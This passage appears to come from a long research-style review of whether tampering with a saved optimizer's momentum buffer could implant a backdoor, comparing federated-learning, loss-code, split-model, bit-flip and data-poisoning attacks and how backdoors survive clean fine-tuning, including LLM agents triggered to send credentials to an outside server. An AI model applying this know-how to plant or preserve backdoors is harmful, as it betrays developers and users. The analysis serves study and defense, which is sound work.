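An attacker needs the current weights to design the edit, and the learning rate and momentum coefficient to scale it. Someone who can rewrite a checkpoint can normally read it too, and PyTorch stores both settings next to the momentum buffer. However, the learning rate schedule for later steps may exist only in the training code. If the learning rate drops to a tenth ten steps after the restart, the weights receive only 69% of the intended edit. If it drops at the restart itself, they receive 10%. Garg and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 suggest how much this could matter, since attack success fell from 91% to 18% when the limit on the change to each weight fell from 0.005 to 0.002. The comparison is rough because they optimized the edit separately for each limit, while a lower learning rate would shrink an edit designed to be applied in full.

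The weights also change while the momentum buffer applies the edit. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Its attacker shares a machine with a victim who is fine-tuning a public model, and flips bits of the weights in memory without being able to read the weights. The attacker chooses the bits in advance by fine-tuning copies of the same public model.

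The choices carried over to the victim's model, even when the victim used a different optimizer or learning rate. The average attack success rate was 97.8% after 11 to 49 bit flips, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1% on average. So approximate knowledge of the weights can be enough. But Cai and colleagues flipped bits at several points during training to reinforce the backdoor, while a state-only attacker who tampers with one checkpoint has a single attempt.

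### When the gradients push back

The size condition assumes that the gradients stay the same as the weights shift. This is a good approximation for a small edit along flat directions of the loss. In the steep one-weight example from the previous section, the weight moved at most a quarter of the distance the formula predicts, and then returned.

The toy classifier avoids this problem because its edit has no effect on ordinary pictures, but real edits usually have some. The edit that gave ResNet-20 an attack success rate of 91% also lowered its clean accuracy by four points, which suggests that it raised the loss on ordinary images. Clean gradients would then oppose the edit from the first steps of its delivery. The larger the edit, the more the gradients change along the way, and the less useful the formula is for predicting the final weights.

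An attacker could try to allow for this by simulating the next few dozen steps. The simulation would need the training data or something similar, and the order of the batches would still be uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with tiny changes to saved states, a different batch order led to quite different weights in some stretches of training.

A second reason to expect resistance is that fine-tuning or random noise can remove backdoors made by very small edits, as Hong and colleagues point out. In a state-only attack, the edit always happens during further training on clean data, so it has to withstand that training from the start.

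### Adam changes the shape of the edit

With plain momentum, the edit to the weights is a scaled copy of the change to the buffer. Adam divides by √s, so the same change to the buffer can move different weights by different amounts. Suppose an attacker adds 0.001 to the stored average m for two weights, with η = 0.001. If √s is 0.01 for the first weight and 0.0001 for the second, the first moves by about 0.0009 and the second by about 0.09. If the attacker ignored s, weights that normally have small gradients would move much too far, distorting the edit.

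The checkpoint also contains s, which changes by only about 2% over 22 steps if gradients are zero, so the distortion is largely predictable. Dividing by √s can also make the size condition easier to meet. At η = 0.001, moving a weight by 0.005 takes a change to m of about 0.56 √s, roughly half the usual size of that weight's gradient. With plain momentum, moving the weight by the same amount takes a change of 0.56 regardless of gradient size, and gradients in a large network are usually far below 1. At the smaller learning rates typical of fine-tuning, Adam requires a proportionally larger change, reaching 56 √s at η = 0.00001.

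The prediction fails if the push itself disturbs training. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes image classifiers that became unstable early in training with Adam. Their gradients spiked and soon fell again, but s stayed large for a long time and kept the steps small. If a tampered m caused a similar spike, the enlarged s would shrink the rest of the push and slow any correction by clean gradients.

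### No more power than editing the weights

An attacker might be able to rewrite the buffer before every step instead of once. The update is then

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ημ v(t) − η g(t)

and the attacker is free to choose v(t). Since it has as many entries as there are weights, the next weights can be anything at all. The attacker does not know the next gradient exactly, which causes an error of η times the misjudgement, but can correct for it one step later. Control of the buffer at every step is therefore control of the weights.

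Tampering with the momentum buffer adds nothing to what someone who can edit the weights can already do. That person could wait until the tampered buffer would have changed the weights, then write the same change directly into the checkpoint. A single edit to the buffer also gives less control than a single edit to the weights, because it takes effect later and gradients can distort it in the meantime.

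A state-only attack differs in where and when the tampering is visible. At the handover, the weights are still clean and the model responds correctly to triggered inputs. About 44 steps later, the edit is in the weights and the momentum buffer holds almost no trace of it. Only someone who examines the saved state before the restart, or the weights after it, can find the tampering.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) considers similar attacks on auxiliary parts of the training system, such as the buffer that stores a model's recent experience. A corrupted part affects the finished model's answers only by leading training to produce backdoored weights. It can corrupt every later model, even one trained from scratch, for as long as it stays in the system, whereas a tampered momentum buffer does not persist in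 this way. Malicious software inside the training system can also act at every step. In *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a software extension amplifies the gradients of a few poisoned examples until the model learns the backdoor.

### No direct demonstration so far

Searches combining "backdoor" with "optimizer state", "momentum buffer" or "checkpoint tampering" returned no experiment in which someone altered only a stored buffer, resumed clean training and then measured the attack success rate. They returned work on weight edits, malicious training code and attacks by participants in federated learning.

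The paper with the closest title is *Double Momentum Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, by Panigrahi, Bouacida and Mohapatra. Their attacker keeps two momentums, one from malicious inputs and one from the original inputs, and uses both to update the model. The attacker keeps supplying malicious gradients during training, so the experiment does not test whether a single change to a saved optimizer state would be enough to implant a backdoor.

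AATMF's *Checkpoint Poisoning*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "optimizer state manipulation" as one variant. It rates checkpoint poisoning as a whole as critical but reports no experiment on this variant, so the rating is not evidence that the attack works.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would compare a checkpoint with an altered momentum buffer against one with the matching edit made directly to its weights, and against one whose buffer received a random change of the same norm. The first comparison would measure how much of the backdoor is lost when the change reaches the weights through the optimizer. The second would separate the effect of the chosen direction from that of any equally large change.

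## What have experiments on tampered training shown?

In several published experiments, attackers who controlled only part of a training run implanted backdoors. Depending on the experiment, they controlled one client in federated learning, the code that calculates the loss, or one block of layers in a model split across machines. All of them either kept feeding malicious gradients to the optimizer or changed the weights directly, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of a single change to a stored momentum buffer.

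### The double momentum attack

The experiment that involves momentum most directly is the double momentum attack, which Panigrahi and colleagues published in 2023 in the high-school section of the *Journal of Student Research*. Their attacker controls one client in federated learning. The client holds ordinary examples with correct labels and backdoor examples with labels that the attacker chose. It keeps a separate momentum buffer for each set, written c for the clean examples and b for the backdoor examples, and moves the weights along a weighted sum of the two:

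c(t+1) = μ c(t) + g_c(t)

b(t+1) = μ b(t) + g_b(t)

θ* = θ(t) − η [α c(t+1) + (1 − α) b(t+1)]

Here g_c and g_b are the gradients on the two sets, and α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the clean examples count. The original formulas put the learning rate inside the buffers, which makes no difference as long as the rate is constant.

The client then enlarges its update before sending it. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round and the server averages their updates. Multiplying the attacker's update by ten cancels the division by ten, so the new shared model is the attacker's model θ* plus a tenth of the sum of the honest clients' updates. The client also alters its loss and caps the length of its update to make the update look ordinary.

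Panigrahi and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, with one attacker in every round. The first used handwritten digits from EMNIST, split among 3,383 clients that each held about 100 digits by one writer. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The second used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with 20 broad classes and 500 clients, and the attacker tried to make the model mistake fish for aquatic mammals. In the baseline attack, the attacker also trained on clean and backdoor data and enlarged its update, but did not use the double momentum method.

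| Task | Average attack success rate, double momentum | Average attack success rate, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 95.8% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 40.7% |

The EMNIST figures are averages over 300 rounds with an attacker present in every round, so they depend partly on how quickly the model learned the backdoor. Clean accuracy at the end of that run was nearly the same in the two cases compared (94.52% and 94.6%).

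The trigger here is semantic because it is the handwriting of particular people. However, the attack success rate counts 7s that the model reads as 1s, while clean accuracy covers only the other digits. A model that read everyone's 7s as 1s would therefore score well on both measures, although that would be an ordinary defect and not a backdoor. Testing 7s by other writers separately would distinguish the two.

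### Why two buffers are no different from one

Whether the experiment says anything about momentum depends on what the second buffer adds. Let v = αc + (1 − α)b be the weighted sum that moves the weights. Adding up the two buffer equations with the same weights gives

v(t+1) = μ v(t) + α g_c(t) + (1 − α) g_b(t)

This is the ordinary momentum equation with a mixed gradient. Since the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, the mixed gradient belongs to a single loss:

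L = α L_clean + (1 − α) L_backdoor

Using two buffers therefore gives exactly the same weights as ordinary training on the mixed loss with one buffer. For example, suppose α = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and the buffers start empty. On one weight, the clean gradients are 2 and then 1, and the backdoor gradients are −4 and then 3. After two steps, the clean buffer c is 2.8 and the backdoor buffer b is −0.6, so their weighted sum is 1.1. The mixed gradients are −1 and then 2, so a single buffer also ends at −0.9 + 2 = 1.1.

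With α = 0.8, the mixed loss equals, on average, the loss on a batch of 80 clean and 20 backdoor examples. The double momentum attack is then equivalent to one client poisoning its data and enlarging its update. The altered loss does not affect the result, because the algebra holds for any vectors g_c and g_b.

The equality requires both gradients to come from the same weights and both buffers to use the same μ. The formulas meet both conditions, but the accompanying text describes training on the two sets as separate stages. If each stage took many steps along its own path, the equality would hold only approximately.

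Using different coefficients would break it. With μ = 0.99 instead of 0.9 for the backdoor buffer, each backdoor gradient would eventually push the weights ten times as far, over a longer period.

Two copies of Adam would also behave differently from one, because each would divide by its own √s. Suppose a weight has a steady clean gradient of −1 and a steady backdoor gradient of 0.01, with α = 0.5. Separate copies would take full-size steps in opposite directions, which would cancel. A single Adam would take full-size steps in the direction set by the clean gradient.

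Keeping two buffers therefore can't explain the lead of 27 percentage points on EMNIST if the client followed the published formulas. The lead might come from the balance between clean and backdoor data, from the altered loss, or from momentum itself if the baseline client used less of it or none. Panigrahi and colleagues credit momentum with making the attack faster and steadier. Speed is a doubtful explanation because the cap on the update's length limits what faster local steps can achieve. Steadiness is more plausible because momentum smooths out differences between batches, and the success rate fluctuated less than the baseline's. Two further runs on the same mixed loss, one with a single buffer and one with μ = 0, would have tested this.

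### The attacker's momentum coefficient

Lachnit and Karame came closer to isolating the effect of momentum by varying the malicious clients' momentum coefficient separately from the honest clients' and keeping the other settings fixed. Of the 15 attack papers they compared, 12 gave malicious clients a coefficient of 0.9 and two gave them no momentum. So most of these attacks already accumulate backdoor gradients in a momentum buffer, as the double momentum attack does.

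In their main experiments, Lachnit and Karame ran four attacks against ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients taking part in each round. The attacks began after 1,000 rounds, when training had nearly converged, and lasted 200 rounds. Momentum affected the attacks in the same way as the learning rate, but less strongly. Lachnit and Karame attribute the similarity to each client having little data, which makes successive gradients similar, so momentum mostly lengthens the steps.

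A rough calculation shows why the effect is limited. A client with 500 images, batches of 64 and two epochs takes about 14 steps. If the gradient g stayed constant, the weights would move by 14ηg without momentum. With momentum and an initially empty buffer, they would move by about 51ηg at μ = 0.8, 71ηg at μ = 0.9 and 101ηg at μ = 0.99. Raising μ from 0.8 to 0.99 only doubles the attacker's update, whereas raising the learning rate can increase it without such a limit.

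Lachnit and Karame also analysed a very small network on a toy task. The benefit of raising the attacker's learning rate levelled off, but they did not see this with the attacker's momentum. The next section covers how the honest clients' momentum affects a backdoor's persistence.

These experiments changed how much of the buffer each step keeps, but not what the buffer contains. In Lachnit and Karame's equations, every client starts every round with an empty buffer, so a vector planted in a buffer during one round could reach the next only through the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues' formulas number the buffers by round, which suggests that their attacker carries them over.

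### Changing the loss calculation

A malicious client controls its whole training process, but the attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* controls only the code that computes the loss. The attack leaves the owner's data, network, learning rate and optimizer unchanged, and the attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model. The malicious code can compute gradients, but it can't apply them to the weights because it has no access to the optimizer.

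During the attack, the code calculates the usual loss on each batch and a second loss on copies of the batch that have the trigger added and carry the attacker's label. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses, and the rest of the software trains on that. The double momentum attack uses the same kind of mixture, but here the code works out the balance during training.

To do so, it chooses the loss weights that make the mixed gradient as short as possible. Suppose the clean gradient has length 3, the backdoor gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles. The shortest mixture gives the clean loss a weight of 0.1 and the backdoor loss a weight of 0.9. A small step against this mixed gradient lowers both losses equally fast.

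| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy without the backdoor | Clean accuracy with it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | one pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | a toy in the picture | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned | a film director's name | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

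In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker's target label was "hen", and models without the backdoor gave it to almost none of the triggered images. In the film review experiments, the backdoor was meant to make the model label as positive any review that mentioned the name, but a model without the backdoor already did so for 53% of these reviews.

Another experiment measured how much the balance between losses matters. A model read two-digit numbers, and two triggers made it add or multiply the digits instead. With fixed, equal weights for the three losses, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, and it carried out the two hidden tasks 93% and 94% of the time. With automatic weights, all three figures were between 95% and 96%. The balance can therefore affect both the main and hidden tasks, though the difference here was much smaller than the 27 points between the double momentum attack and its baseline.

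In the momentum equation, adding a vector p to the gradient at one step has the same effect as adding p/μ to the buffer just before that step. With a momentum optimizer, each step of the loss attack is therefore equivalent to a small change to the buffer, which the unmodified optimizer carries into the weights. But the attack consists of a very large number of these changes. In the run from scratch, the attack code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2, after the second cut in the learning rate. With 1.28 million images and batches of 256, the remaining 30 epochs contain about 150,000 steps.

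The code also recomputes the backdoor gradient from the current weights at each attacked step, so later changes can correct earlier ones that have gone wrong or faded. Each change is modest, since the mixed gradient is never longer than the clean gradient when the code computes a fresh balance. A state-only attacker would have to put the whole effect into one large vector, with no chance to correct it.

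Later work applies the idea to language models. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), malicious model code adds its own gradients while the owner fine-tunes the model. It adds them only to the last layers, to interfere less with the owner's task.

### An attack from one part of a split model

In pipeline parallelism, several machines train a model together, each holding a block of consecutive layers. Each machine sends its outputs to the next machine and gradients to the previous one. The experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, used this setup. The attacker held the second of four blocks, which contained four of the model's 16 layers. It could not read the prompts or answers, and it could change only its own block's weights.

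To prepare its edit, the attacker trained its own block in a copy of the public starting model for 500 steps, keeping the other three blocks fixed. The training examples paired unsafe prompts with refusals, or with harmful answers if the prompt ended in the word "SUDO". The edit was the difference between the trained and original weights.

The joint fine-tuning lasted 750 steps. The attacker added the last of the ten portions at step 250 and did not interfere during the remaining 500. Ersoy and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94%, using a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

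Of these attacks, this one is the most like a state-only attack, because the attacker never adjusted the edit as the weights changed. But the attacker applied the edit directly to the weights and did not tamper with the optimizer, AdamW, whose averages continued to track the gradients from training.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how much AdamW's average of gradients, m, would have to change to produce the same edit. The preparation used a learning rate of 0.000005. Adam's steps normally stay within about one learning rate per weight, so 500 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.0025 at most. Moving a weight that far with a single change to m, at the same learning rate, takes a change of about 56 √s, where √s is the usual size of that weight's gradient. Each of the ten portions would take 5.6 √s. Most weights probably moved less than the maximum, which would lower these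 figures.

An edit delivered through momentum would be closer in speed to the all-at-once edit, which the attacker added in full at the start, than to the gradual one. According to Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a description of the experiment by the company where two of its authors work, the all-at-once edit caused a large spike in the validation loss. Later safety training erased that edit but not the gradual one. Speed may not be the only reason, because the all-at-once edit went through 750 steps of fine-tuning, while the last portion of the gradual edit went through only 500.

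A dishonest machine could also affect the optimizer state of its neighbours. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that machines in current systems of this kind exchange outputs and gradients without verifying them. A neighbour would add a false gradient to its momentum buffer like any other, so the attacker would not need access to the neighbour's computer.

Ersoy and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lu and colleagues (2024), in which a machine flipped the signs of the outputs it passed forward and sent noise backward. This made the whole model worse without targeting any particular behaviour. The accidental hardware faults that Altenbernd and colleagues studied were also undirected. Both cases show that corrupted gradients can harm training, but not that a neighbour could use them to implant a backdoor.

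Cai and colleagues flipped bits in a model's memory during fine-tuning, and the attack worked on four network designs. It is the clearest example of a short disturbance that training makes permanent. A bit flipped in a finished model's memory normally disappears when the software reloads the weights from disk. But if the flip happens during fine-tuning, the optimizer continues from the altered weights, and the owner then saves the result.

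### How often the attacker could intervene

The experiments differ mainly in how many times the attacker intervened and whether it could take the current weights into account.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Interventions | Adjusted to the current weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double momentum | one client's data, loss and update | one per round, for 300 rounds on EMNIST | yes |
| Loss code | the loss calculation | about 150,000 steps when training on ImageNet from scratch | yes |
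| Split model | the weights of a quarter of the layers | 10 | no |
| Bit flips | 11 to 49 bits of the weights | several rounds | no, chosen in advance on copies |
| State-only attack (untested) | the momentum buffer | 1 | no |

In every tested case, controlling a small part of training was enough for the attack to succeed. Only the double momentum attack changed the optimizer's procedure. The split-model and bit-flip attacks change the weights directly, so unlike a state-only attack, they don't rely on the optimizer to make the change.

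The loss attack could help to close this gap. An experimenter could run the altered code for 10,000 steps, then for 1,000, 100 and ten, follow each run with clean training, and measure the attack success rate at the end. Each attacked step makes a small change to the momentum buffer, so if a backdoor still formed within a few dozen steps, an attack that alters only the optimizer state would be more plausible. If no backdoor formed, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who rewrites a checkpoint can store a vector far larger than any ordinary gradient.

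## Would the backdoor survive further training?

A backdoor implanted through the momentum buffer lasts only as long as clean training leaves the altered weights mostly unchanged. The manipulated buffer has a negligible effect on updates after the first few dozen steps, and momentum in the clean training may speed up the backdoor's removal.

"Persistent" could describe either the altered buffer or the behaviour it leaves behind, but only the behaviour matters to an attacker. The behaviour lasts as long as the weights that produce it, even though the change to the buffer is almost gone after 44 steps at μ = 0.9.

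### How clean training erases a backdoor

The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. Write g_b for its gradient and g_c for the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. One step of plain gradient descent on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

−η g_b · g_c

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contains no triggers. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged to a first approximation.

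Suppose a model has two weights, the first affecting both ordinary and triggered inputs and the second affecting only triggered ones. Let the clean-loss gradient be g_c = (0.2, 0), the backdoor-loss gradient g_b = (−0.3, −0.4) and the learning rate η = 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is −0.06, so one clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.006. If the backdoor depended only on the second weight, with g_b = (0, −0.4), the inner product would be zero and clean training would not affect the backdoor. The toy classifier with the always-black corner pixel is an example of this second case.

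Survival also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. In a logistic model, a triggered input gets the attacker's label with a probability of 82% if its score is 1.5 and 99.9% if its score is 7. To bring that probability down to 50%, clean training has to lower the first score by 1.5 and the second by 7. Attack success can therefore stay near 100% for a long time while the backdoor loss slowly rises.

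With momentum, the weights move along the buffer instead of the current gradient, so the buffer replaces g_c in the formula. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a method for reducing forgetting, uses this version to estimate how a momentum step changes the loss on material the model has already mastered. After a state-only attack, the buffer contains what remains of the planted change and the clean gradients accumulated since the restart.

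In the two-weight example, suppose the attacker adds −5 to the second weight's buffer entry, with μ = 0.9 and an otherwise empty buffer. If both gradients stayed fixed, the planted change would lower the backdoor loss by 0.18 in the first step, and the clean gradient would raise it by 0.006. The planted part would then shrink while the clean part built up towards 0.06 per step. The clean part would be larger from the 14th step, and by the 39th it would have cancelled the attacker's whole gain. The example exaggerates the speed of forgetting because real clean gradients rarely push in one direction for that long. Still, the attacker changes the buffer only once, while further training adds a clean gradient at every step.

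### Backdoors in language-model agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same first-order formula to study which backdoors survive further training. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. The attacker supplies a backdoored model, and a developer unaware of the backdoor trains the model further on clean data. The trigger is a code comment, and the attacker wants the agent to respond with a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server.

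The developer first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. The attack success rate, measured on 100 inputs containing the trigger, fell sharply during fine-tuning and hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
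|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because the weights had far less opportunity to change. It ran for 150 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.0000005, while fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps at a rate 100 times as high. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens backdoors less than fine-tuning does.

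Zhan and colleagues then examined two properties of the 7-billion-weight model before the developer's training. The first, backdoor strength, is higher when the backdoor loss is lower. The second, gradient compatibility, is the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, so its sign predicts whether the first clean training steps will help or harm the backdoor.

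Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in either backdoor strength or compatibility. With compatibility close to zero, the weakest variants kept an attack success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. At similar strength, variants with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor, though not in every case. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so the two could be separated only approximately.

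Adjusting a backdoored model for both properties before release raised attack success after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the model with 7 billion weights. In the largest model, attack success rose from 7% to only 37%, although that model scored higher on both measures than the 7-billion-weight one. The two measures therefore help explain differences between variants of one model but don't predict survival across models. They also describe only the start of fine-tuning, and gradients change over 3,000 steps.

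Training on new clean data removed more of the backdoor than training longer on the same data. Another 3,100 steps on the original records lowered attack success from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on 4,871 unused records lowered it to 2%, while a run that continued on the original records stayed at 16% for the 800 steps that Zhan and colleagues tracked. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so the larger drop may not be due only to their being new.

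The gradient account has some independent support. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared two triggers on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how closely the clean and backdoor gradients point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. After clean fine-tuning, attack success fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the one with 0.60. The comparison covers only two triggers, and the gradients were taken with respect to the model's last-layer representation of the text, not its weights.

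In other experiments, clean fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) implanted backdoors that made tool-using customer-service agents and web-browsing agents leak users' information, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Attack success stayed above 90% for the customer-service agents after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples, mostly of general tool use. It stayed at 100% for the web agents after fine-tuning on the original training data without the poisoned examples.

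The backdoor also survived reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The share of tasks completed rose from 35% to 45%, and attack success stayed at about 99.7%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the rewards never penalized the backdoor.

These results are hard to reconcile in detail with those of Zhan and colleagues. A mismatch between the clean data and the backdoor's setting can't fully explain the difference, because the web agents trained on a cleaned version of the same data that had carried the backdoor. The share of poisoned examples doesn't explain it either, since it was 50% for the customer-service agents, 25% for the web agents, and about half in the work of Zhan and colleagues. Boisvert and colleagues did not measure strength or compatibility, so their backdoors may have started out stronger or met less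 opposition from the clean gradients.

In all of these experiments, the attacker began with a backdoor that worked on nearly every triggered input. A backdoor delivered through momentum would still be forming while clean training opposed it, and it might also affect ordinary inputs. Zhan and colleagues made two backdoored variants that gave the attacker's command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and clean fine-tuning reduced attack success in both to zero within one pass through the data. Both variants also had negative compatibility, so the experiment doesn't show which property made the backdoors fail. Still, when a backdoor changes answers to ordinary inputs, clean data trains against those changes.

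### Does momentum slow or speed forgetting?

An optimizer's memory can erode what a model has learned. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found this in small language models that learned to classify film reviews and then news stories, with the Adam optimizer carrying its state from the first task into the second. In all 18 runs, the models came to give less total probability to the film-review answers and more to other words.

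For 13 of these runs, they calculated how the stored gradients and the current gradient each affected this drop in probability at every step. Over the 128 steps on the new task, the stored gradients added to the drop and the current gradient opposed it. In one run, the stored gradients contributed a total of 4.59 to the drop. Gradients from 5 to 16 steps earlier contributed 3.38 and older ones from the new task 1.84, while the most recent four reduced the drop by 0.65. Gradients left over from the film-review task contributed only 0.02.

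The momentum buffer inherited from earlier training did not preserve the old behaviour, and it did little to erase it. Most of the damage to that behaviour came from momentum that built up during the new task. However, an attacker could plant a change much larger than this unmodified buffer.

Ruscio and colleagues also cleared the stored average m partway through the new task and continued for 32 steps. They scaled the first step to its original size so that a smaller step would not explain any benefit. Clearing m lowered the final loss on the film-review task in all six models they tested with Adam. However, the benefit almost disappeared when they compared models at equal progress on the new task, a comparison they report for only one model family. Momentum may therefore cause forgetting largely by making new learning faster.

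Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found a related trade-off when they varied the momentum coefficient in a small regression task. Training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting, because too little slowed learning and too much made it unstable.

### Honest momentum against backdoors

The best evidence on momentum and backdoors comes from Lachnit and Karame, who varied the honest clients' momentum coefficient in federated learning. After 200 rounds of attack, they trained for another 4,000 rounds without the attackers. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which attack success exceeded 50%. For each of the honest clients' settings, they took the longest lifespan across the attackers' momentum settings, so the figures below are the attackers' best case.

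| Attack | Main idea | Cut in longest lifespan when honest μ rises from 0.8 to 0.99 | Fall in highest attack success while the attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | adapts the trigger to expected changes in the model | 47% | 6 points |
| Chameleon | makes poisoned examples resemble the target class inside the network | 73% | 18 points |
| DarkFed | trains on synthetic data | 63% | 10 points |
| FCBA | divides the trigger among clients | 85% | 27 points |

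Simple data poisoning followed the same pattern, and its longest backdoor lifespan fell by 63%. But the higher coefficient also lowered clean accuracy, by up to 24.8 percentage points in the experiments with the four attacks. The backdoors may therefore have faded sooner partly because training had become unstable and damaged the model's other abilities too.

The last column suggests another partial explanation, which is that the honest clients' momentum had already weakened the backdoor while the attackers were present, leaving it less strength to lose afterwards. The experiment does not distinguish this weaker start from faster forgetting, but raising the honest clients' momentum coefficient only after the attack ends could do so.

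Lachnit and Karame then ran a regression, which fits each outcome as a weighted sum of the honest clients' learning rate, momentum, weight decay, batch size and number of local epochs. Momentum had no statistically significant effect on attack success, either during or after the attack, or on lifespan. The other four settings all had a significant effect on lifespan.

Both findings can be true because they come from different analyses. The cuts come from comparing the longest lifespans for one attack at a time, at the two ends of the momentum range. The regression pools many experiments, including those in which the researchers varied another setting and left momentum at its usual value. It also fits a straight line, although going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes training far more than going from 0.8 to 0.9. With all five settings included, the regression explains only about 17% of the variation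 in lifespan.

A large percentage reduction in lifespan can amount to only a few rounds. FCBA's 84.62% reduction would fit a fall from 13 rounds to 2. Lifespans this short are plausible, because in the learning-rate experiments three of the four attacks had an average success rate of at most 18% after the attack ended, when guessing gives about 10%. The average lifespan in the regression was about 159 rounds, and its estimate for momentum had a standard error of 23 rounds, so it could not reliably detect a cut of 11 rounds.

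The effect of momentum was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a useful reduction as well as with none. The estimate was a reduction of 19 rounds for a typical increase in momentum, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 65 rounds to an increase of 26. In their recommended settings, Lachnit and Karame kept momentum (0.9) and weight decay at their usual values, but used a higher learning rate, more local epochs and smaller batches.

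The one-weight example from the section on how long a change lasts suggests when momentum should speed up forgetting. The table shows how long training takes to halve a shift in the weight for different values of μ, with η = 0.1.

| Momentum coefficient μ | Half-life in a nearly flat direction (h = 0.001) | Half-life in a steep direction (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 1,380 steps | about 6 steps |
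| 0.9 | about 690 steps | about 13 steps |
| 0.99 | about 140 steps | about 140 steps |

With higher momentum, clean training undoes a weight shift more slowly in steep directions, where the shift soon disappears anyway, but faster in nearly flat directions, where a backdoor has the best chance of lasting. In a completely flat direction, the shift is permanent at any μ.

These half-lives assume a momentum buffer that carries over from step to step, as in ordinary training. The clients in Lachnit and Karame's experiments started each round with an empty buffer, so higher momentum mostly made their updates larger. In both settings, momentum amplifies the effect of the clean gradients. It can carry a planted edit into the weights, but it does not keep the edit there. If clean data opposes the edit even slightly, unmanipulated momentum is likely to make it fade sooner.

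## How does this compare with attacks that act only on the training data?

Data-only attacks need less access than a state-only attack, require no knowledge of the weights, and have worked in many experiments. Both kinds of attack act through the momentum buffer, because every gradient from a poisoned example enters it before reaching the weights. But poisoned data keeps producing new gradients for as long as it stays in the training set, and tampering with the buffer gives the weights only a single push.

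### Ordinary data poisoning

In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and pairs them with the wrong answer. In the toy classifier described earlier, clean training never changes the weight of the always-black corner pixel. Suppose an attacker adds pictures with a white corner and the label "stop sign". When such a picture has a score of −3, the gradient for that weight is about −0.95, and the next step raises it. When the score reaches 3, the gradient is only about −0.05. The updates shrink as the classifier learns the backdoor and grow again if clean training weakens it.

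The attacker therefore doesn't have to design an edit to the weights in advance, as a state-only attacker does, because the optimizer finds one.

Access to the training data is also easier to get than access to the optimizer. Developers collect much of the training text for language models from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training set.

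Earlier studies assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be a very large amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random word pieces. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

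Souly and colleagues' attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the perplexity of the triggered text rose by more than 200, well above the rise of 50 they count as a success. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

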